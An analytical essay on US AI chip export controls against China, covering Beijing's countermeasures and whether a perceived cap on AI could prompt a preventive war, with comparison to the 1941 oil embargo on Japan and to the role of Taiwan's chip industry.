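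The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, explains that under the proposed controls, exporting a large model's core technology could require a licence if training took 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. BIS had chosen the same number for the AI Diffusion Rule. A licence could also be required if the model has two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, or meets a standard for world-leading ability. The controls are still a draft, but companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies.

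The draft cannot be retaliation for the November rule because of its date. It may be a response to American controls in general, but Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) calls it routine and points out that most AI technology would remain free to export. The draft shows that Chinese officials can write a threshold for AI capability. They have used one to decide which technology may leave China, but have not proposed one to Washington as a limit on what Chinese laboratories may build.

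### When Beijing held back

China had less leverage in October 2022, and less freedom to use it. The party congress was days away, the regulations on dual-use exports did not yet exist, and no Chinese agency had tried banning mineral exports to the United States. China's complaint to the World Trade Organization, filed 66 days after the controls, had almost no downside for China. But it could not have forced the United States to act, because the United States had been blocking appointments to the organisation's appeals body, leaving that body unable to issue final rulings.

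Reuters reported in early October 2023 that American officials, by contrast, had told Beijing to expect that year's update to the chip rules within weeks, hoping to keep relations stable. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had also agreed during her August visit to hold regular exchanges with Chinese officials on export control enforcement. China responded with the graphite licences, which covered exports to all countries but did not ban them, and Xi still met Biden near San Francisco in November.

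The warning may have helped, since it spared Xi the embarrassment of a surprise weeks before a summit. But Xi wanted the summit anyway, because China's economy was weak and foreign investment was falling. Advance notice also gave Beijing time to prepare a response, which might explain why MOFCOM had its graphite announcement ready in three days. One case is not enough to separate these effects. The December 2024 rules are consistent with the idea that notice alone does not prevent retaliation, since newspapers had been predicting them for weeks and China still retaliated.

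### A threat without a countermeasure

On 17 November 2026, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The remote-access rule took effect two days later, so Washington had persisted in the ordinary sense of the word. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen the same day. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that official Chinese accounts quoted Xi as saying the two countries should manage differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation.

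Beijing then passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November, and the ban would have returned if MOFCOM had done nothing. On 24 November, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Around the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, the largest Boeing order by a Chinese airline since 2017, according to The Straits Times.

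China kept its leverage. The previous suspension lasted a year, and this one lasts two months. The ban on dual-use exports to the American military was never suspended. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing has kept a "re-escalation switch", and it does have one, since MOFCOM could restore the suspended ban by letting the suspension expire. But Zhao is an academic, and he said only that Beijing might use the switch if Washington's next move on chips went further. An American official could not tell from his remark whether another blacklisting would be enough to prompt that.

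Beijing had several reasons to wait. Xi faces a party congress in 2027, at which observers expect him to seek a fourth term, and he has been removing senior officials. He was also due to see Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Nobody yet knew how much harm the rule would do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open which existing data-centre contracts qualify for the 90-day transition. If BIS grants many licences, Chinese companies may lose little.

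The deadlines will make waiting harder. The truce expires on 10 January and the minerals suspension on 27 January, but data centres have until 17 February to obtain their licences. Unless Beijing extends the suspension again, it must decide about the minerals three weeks before the licensing deadline.

### Were the robot controls retaliation?

On 30 November, fourteen days after the American rule, China announced that it would require licences to export certain legged and wheel-legged robots from 29 December. The controls apply to machines that meet performance thresholds, such as moving at 20 kilometres an hour and working in temperatures above 55°C or below minus 30°C, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). China is strong in this market too, having made 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three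 quarters of 2026.

MOFCOM did not link its robot export controls to chips. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that the ministry cited national security and the robots' military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and said it had notified some other governments in advance. In July the US Federal Communications Commission had added advanced foreign-made robots to a list of equipment it considers an unacceptable security risk. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the Chinese move "tit-for-tat" for that decision.

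The subject matter supports this explanation and the timing fits the chip rule better, but neither is strong evidence. In the same article, the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise offers a third explanation, that China is placing controls, one by one, on the technologies in which its companies play a key part. If he is right, the robot controls would have come sooner or later without any American provocation. The measure also hurts Chinese companies. Shares in Unitree, which earns more than 40 percent of its revenue abroad, fell as much as 9.2 percent after the announcement. If Beijing had only wanted to punish Washington over chips, it could have let the mineral ban return a few days earlier.

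Two Foreign Ministry spokespeople commented in early December, but neither announced a countermeasure. Asked on December 3 about Nvidia chips diverted to China, Mao Ning said only that China's position on the controls was "consistent", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2026* (2026). The next day, Guo Jiakun warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

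### From Geneva to New York

Governments can also retaliate by refusing to talk. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America, protested against American restrictions and suppression in AI. The two sides issued no joint statement.

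No second round of talks followed under Biden. The chip controls probably contributed, because Chinese officials could ask why they should discuss AI safety with a government that was trying to deny them the hardware. But the approaching American election also gave both sides a reason to wait. The dispute did not rule out all agreement, since Xi and Biden made their pledge on nuclear weapons in Lima six months after the first round.

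Trump and Xi revived the idea of US-China talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would serve the United States by giving it insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer for trade talks and the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, MOFCOM called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

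There was some confusion about how many sessions had been held because Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue at their Washington summit, a few days after the New York meeting. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and set the next session for November. In mid-November, Bloomberg still described the first AI safety dialogue as upcoming.

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session would be on 27 November. On the 24th, Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still listed it as due that month. It is uncertain whether the two sides met on the 27th. If they did, Beijing kept to the schedule eleven days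 after a rule it said was meant to suppress Chinese AI.

The published accounts do not show that chips were part of the AI dialogue. MOFCOM's summary of the New York talks mentions tariffs, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of the truce, but not export controls. In Shenzhen, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation and had not talked much about Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

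Chips may well have come up in private. Bessent and He run both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so either could raise a chip licence and an AI incident together. In Geneva, by contrast, foreign-policy and security officials led the delegations, and the meeting was not part of any trade negotiation. Having the same officials run both would make it easier for Washington to offer hardware in return for restraint on AI. It also makes it easier for Beijing to suspend the safety talks when it objects to US chip policy. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought a "grand bargain" on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

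## Could a perceived cap on AI raise the risk of war?

China has answered the chip controls with mineral bans, protests and a squeeze on Nvidia's sales, but never with force. The argument that the controls could still help to cause a war depends on what Chinese leaders expect to happen next, and it runs as follows:

1. AI will largely decide which countries are powerful.
2. The controls will keep China behind in AI, whatever China does.
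3. China will therefore be weaker relative to the United States in ten years than it is now.
4. If a conflict is coming anyway, China would do better to fight it sooner.

Political scientists call a war fought for the last of these reasons a preventive war. A government can start one just because it believes that its rival will grow stronger and that no promise will stop the rival from using that strength, even if it wants no new territory and has not misjudged the rival. The first two steps are the most doubtful for China, because Beijing may not think AI is decisive and has seen Washington relax the controls more than once.

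### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Liberal theorists argue that trade discourages war because fighting would destroy it. Realists reply that trade makes a country vulnerable to being cut off. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the effect depends on what leaders expect. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to lose access may start to consider war. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015) reviews the theory and the history behind it.

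In his reply to critics in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Copeland illustrates dependence with a country whose economy grows from 100 units to 110 through trade. Its industries come to rely on foreign supplies, so if its trading partner cuts off trade, the economy falls to 85. Copeland counts the whole drop of 25 units as dependence, while a liberal would count only the 10 units gained from trade. The country may get back to 100 within five years, but its rivals may have reached 115, 120 or 130 by then.

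The last part of the example fits AI chips well. China's own chip output is growing, but Huawei may still fall further behind Nvidia. Copeland also describes a "trade-security spiral", in which states that distrust their suppliers try to depend on them less, and so make each other more suspicious. The United States and China have done this with chips and rare earths since 2018.

Copeland tested the theory on 40 crises and wars involving great powers between 1790 and 1991 and claimed support in 86.7 percent of them. In the same roundtable, Benjamin Fordham objected that Copeland had studied only wars, crises and the periods leading up to them. Because the sample leaves out great powers that stayed at peace, such as the United States and Britain after 1896, it cannot show how often a state that expects to lose trade remains peaceful. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*,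 add that the theory does not tie expectations to objective features of the international system. An analyst can therefore too easily decide after a war that the attacker must have been pessimistic.

China has had little time to form stable expectations about its access to US chips, because Washington has repeatedly withheld a chip and later allowed its sale. This inconsistency made the controls a poor red line, but by Copeland's reasoning it also made them less dangerous, since a government that may get the chips later has less reason to fight now. A firm ban would make Washington's position clearer but could frighten Beijing more.

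### The oil cutoff of 1941

Writers on this subject most often cite the American embargo on Japan as a precedent. In the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and was allied with Germany, which had just invaded the Soviet Union. Japan's leaders were debating whether to attack the Soviet Union too or move south towards the oil and rubber of South-East Asia. Roosevelt knew about the debate and called it "a real drag-down and knock-out fight", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

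In July Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in American banks on 26 July. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and now needed American licences to pay for it. Roosevelt intended to keep granting them because he feared Japan would treat a full cutoff as an act of war, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*. But a three-man committee dominated by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, controlled the licences while Roosevelt and his senior advisers were away. Acheson wanted a "bullet-proof freeze" and did not think it would provoke a war. Oil shipments stopped in August, and Roosevelt let the cutoff stand when he learned of it.

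Washington wanted to keep Japan out of South-East Asia, whose loss would have weakened Britain's war against Germany. It also wanted to stop Japan from attacking the Soviet Union from the east while Germany attacked from the west, which is the aim the historian Akira Iriye stresses in *American reaction*.

Japan's leaders believed the freeze left them limited time to act. On 31 July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for two years, or eighteen months if it went to war, and had better fight soon. He also said he was not sure Japan could win. The United States would restore the oil only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and withdrew its forces from China and Indochina. According to Copeland, Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions relaxed and moved definitively towards war only in late November.

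The naval balance was also turning against Japan. The United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme in 1940, and Japanese officers expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. Japan would therefore have had some reason to hurry even with a secure oil supply. Noguchi (2007), in *Theory of Power Shifts and the Pacific War*, argues that only a theory of shifting power can explain why the war began when it did.

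### What historians dispute

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that Japan's leaders were not simply irrational. In HistoryNet's account of his argument, they had to choose between three terrible options, which were economic ruin, giving up China on American orders, and war against a much stronger country. They chose war, the one option that offered some hope of keeping Japan a great power. Fordham suggests that different leaders might have chosen otherwise, since assassinations in the 1930s had helped remove moderates from Japanese politics.

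In *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), Michael Barnhart traced the origins of the war much further back, to army officers who had watched Germany run short of supplies in the First World War and concluded that Japan had to become self-sufficient. The search for resources took Japan into China, where the fighting made it more dependent on American oil and metal. On this view, the embargo greatly strengthened an existing ambition. Beijing's drive for self-reliance in chips also began before the October 2022 rules, though Beijing has pursued it mostly by building factories.

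Historians disagree about whether the cutoff was deliberate. Acheson's role suggests that officials turned a limited measure into a total one. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of an American policy dating from just after the First World War. Copeland, more controversially, thinks Roosevelt realised that Japan would use any oil deal to attack the Soviet Union, so he kept the sanctions knowing they would draw Japan south. Robert Butow, writing in Prologue Magazine, says archival research does not support the related claim that Roosevelt used the freeze to goad Japan into attacking Pearl Harbor. Copeland and Butow may disagree less than they first appear to, because Roosevelt could have accepted a greater risk of war in the Pacific without wanting one.

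The embargo may have partly succeeded as a signal. Patrick Shea, another of the roundtable's reviewers, notes that Japan became less aggressive towards the Soviet Union after the embargo and resumed negotiations with Washington. Copeland himself writes that Tokyo understood the message. If so, the embargo deterred a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union but hastened one to the south. American officials also stated their conditions clearly in 1941, unlike the officials who wrote the chip rules. Those conditions failed to prevent war because Japan's leaders thought accepting them would be worse than fighting a war they might lose.

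In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Record (2009) concludes that deterrence failed on both sides. The Americans overrated sanctions and underestimated Japanese fear and pride, while the Japanese underestimated how hard an angry American public would fight. Record thinks the embargo makes sense only as a way of weakening Japan before an inevitable war, which would make it a policy of denial.

### Where chips differ from oil

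Japan's navy had less fuel with every month of waiting, so delay itself weakened Japan's position, and an admiral could name the month in which his ships would stop. Chips keep working for years after their buyer loses access to new ones, and Chinese engineers keep finding ways to get more from the chips they have. China's stock of computing power has grown since 2022, even if America's has grown faster. Chinese planners cannot calculate a comparable deadline for AI.

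China can also find substitutes for American chips more easily than Japan could for American oil. Japan could not make enough synthetic fuel, and the nearest large oilfields were in the Dutch East Indies, which it could get only by agreement or conquest. China has Huawei's Ascends, smuggled chips, efficient models and a legal, if irregular, supply of H200s. These substitutes are worse than Nvidia's best products, but they give Beijing an alternative to submission or war.

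Japan was also already at war when the embargo began. Its ships and aircraft ran on oil, and Washington was demanding that it give up a conquest for which many thousands of its soldiers had died. China is not fighting a major war, its existing weapons do not need a continuous supply of Nvidia chips, and Washington has not asked it to withdraw from anywhere.

The clearest difference is that Japan wanted all the oil it could still get, while Beijing turned away most of the H200s it could have had. A government that thought it was being shut out of a decisive technology and running out of time would hardly have refused them.

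Despite these objections, the two cases are similar in one way. Copeland argues that Japan feared falling behind the United States and the Soviet Union, which had oil, even though it might have recovered from the cutoff in absolute terms. Chinese leaders could have the same fear about AI even while their own industry is growing. But a government that is falling behind slowly has time to try other remedies and may hope that the trend will reverse.

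### Would losing Taiwan's chips make an attack cheaper?

A dispute over chips could most easily become entangled with the dispute over Taiwan, which might lead to war anyway. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there, including nearly all of Nvidia's best. Some Taiwanese politicians have called the industry a "silicon shield", because China would damage its own economy by attacking the island.

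The controls weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip factories. Washington has made it steadily harder for Chinese companies to have advanced AI chips made there, so China would lose less if a war destroyed the factories. A blockade might even narrow the gap in AI, since it would cut off most of America's new chips while SMIC kept producing in China. A Chinese leader who believed that AI would decide the balance of power and that the cap was permanent might prefer stopping both sides' supplies to letting the American lead grow.

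China still depends on Taiwan for chips, however. The Institute for Progress's forecast for the end of 2027, made before the November rule, implies that China would be using American-designed chips equal to about 5.7 million H100s. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and Huawei has also relied on chips made by TSMC. Chinese makers of phones, cars and appliances buy large quantities of less advanced Taiwanese chips, which the controls mostly don't restrict. Each H200 that Washington licenses gives China slightly more to lose from a war, which is a reason to sell older chips apart from Nvidia's revenue.

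China also could not expect to capture the factories in working order. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. They rely on Dutch machines that need regular servicing, on imported chemicals, and on engineers who might flee or refuse to work. A blockade would also soon stop the factories, since Taiwan imports nearly all its energy.

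AI chips would probably be a minor consideration in a decision by Beijing to go to war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that such a war would cost China almost 17 percent of its GDP in the first year, or about $3 trillion. At $30,000 each, the 5.7 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $170 billion, less than 6 percent of that. Even if the controls denied China all of them, it would have only slightly less to lose from a war, and these figures exclude casualties and the risk of a nuclear exchange. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also far older than the chip industry. The controls could still slightly affect its decision in a crisis that had begun for other reasons.

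### Is AI worth a preventive war?

Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a preventive war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a state that fears a rival's AI breakthrough to be tempted to act while it still can. Much of what they predict is sabotage, which need not lead to war, but a state whose data centres suddenly fail may respond forcefully.

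*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that such AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first.

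Burdette and three colleagues also examined AI and war more generally. According to RAND's summary of their article, they found six ways AI could contribute to a war, including preventive attack, accidents, bad advice from AI systems and social upheaval. They still thought a major war unlikely, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression.

The appendix to Patell and Guest's paper contains a simple condition for preventive war. Suppose a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. If war now would cost a state *c*, being dominated later would cost it *V*, and *p* is the probability that the rival will dominate it, the state does better by fighting only if:

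*p* × *V* > *c*

If domination is twice as bad as war, the state fights when it thinks domination is more than 50 percent likely. Patell and Guest point out that a real adversary would also doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States will get one. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that one is possible at 30 percent, the chance that the United States gets it first at 50 percent, and the chance that the United States would use it to dominate China at 40 percent. The chance of domination is then 6 percent, so domination would have to be about seventeen times as bad as war to justify an attack.

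Now suppose the chip controls convince Beijing that Washington is both hostile and likely to win, raising the last two figures to 70 and 80 percent. The product becomes about 17 percent, and domination would have to be only six times as bad as war to justify an attack. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the American project, domination would have to be twelve times as bad. These figures are invented, but they show how a perceived cap could nearly triple the danger Beijing sees without making war a sensible choice.

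An attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would probably fail. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Data centres are vulnerable. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but during a war already under way. Even a state that won the AI race could not dominate a nuclear power without first limiting that power's retaliation to a tolerable level. Patell and Guest, citing RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) among other work, say this would require meeting many demanding technical conditions.

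Patell and Guest propose that the United States lower the third probability, that it would use its advantage, by credibly promising restraint. They suggest placing assets in escrow, conducting regular diplomacy, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave. They admit that no single measure would be convincing and that adversaries would struggle to verify most of them. Their best argument is that the measures only need to reassure Beijing enough that it doesn't see war as the better option.

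### Could slowing China make war less likely?

Defenders of the controls can argue the opposite, that slowing China would make both countries safer. In a close race, each side fears that the other will suddenly pull ahead, and both are tempted to cut corners on safety. If the United States had a large and steady lead, it would have time to test its systems properly, and China would have less hope of winning with a last-minute push.

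Burdette and Demelash's other main finding gives this reply some support. They think a leading country trying to keep a monopoly on advanced AI is more likely to start a preventive war than a rival trying to prevent that monopoly. One American analyst has already written that Washington should, in some circumstances, consider striking Chinese data centres before China develops such AI. A government has less reason to attack if it can keep its lead by refusing to sell chips.

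But the controls may also help create the monopoly that its owner would later want to protect. A wider lead makes China more likely to lose the race, which raises the second probability in the calculation above. A lead reduces tension only if the country behind thinks it can accept the result, so the case for slowing China is much stronger when Washington also offers some assurance about how it will use its advantage. Washington has not offered any such assurance with the chip rules.

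The US lead in AI has not been very stable. China's legal access to Nvidia's chips has shrunk and recovered as US policy changed, while Chinese models have stayed only months behind. A gap that small and that dependent on US policy is closer to the tight race the controls are supposed to prevent than to a secure lead.

### What Chinese leaders are known to have considered

Historians can read what Nagano told the emperor because Japan lost the war and its records became available. There is no comparable record for Beijing, and no published evidence that Chinese leaders have discussed going to war over the chip controls. The claim that China might go to war over them is an inference by outsiders, most of them American.

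Chinese scholars know Copeland's theory. Hu (2021), then a doctoral student at Peking University, reviewed his book in detail for a Chinese journal of strategic studies. But the review appeared a year before the October 2022 rules, and an academic review is not government policy. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the laboratory whose program beat the best human Go players, as part of American state power. The armed forces evidently take American AI seriously, but this does not show that they are planning an attack.

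The most direct public link between sanctions and Taiwan's chip factories came in May 2022 from Chen Wenling, chief economist at a government-linked think tank. She said that if the West imposed sanctions on China as destructive as those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and seize TSMC. She was describing a broad attack on China's economy, which would be far more severe than anything Washington has done to China's chip supply. China's military had already set its 2027 modernisation goal in 2020, so the chip rules cannot explain that goal.

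Beijing may not accept the first step of the argument. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It also says Chinese intelligence is likely to follow American progress closely, so those doubts could fade if American models kept improving. A cap that looks like part of a trade dispute in 2026 could then look more like a threat to the country's survival, even if BIS made no further changes to its limits.

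The best evidence of Xi's thinking about war is a second-hand account in the Financial Times, which reported in 2024 that he had told Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, that Washington was trying to goad China into attacking Taiwan and that he would not take the bait. He reportedly added that a conflict with the United States would destroy many of China's achievements. Xi had reason to sound peaceful to a European leader, but his remark suggests that he sees an early war as a trap, whereas Japan's leaders in 1941 came to see it as their last chance.
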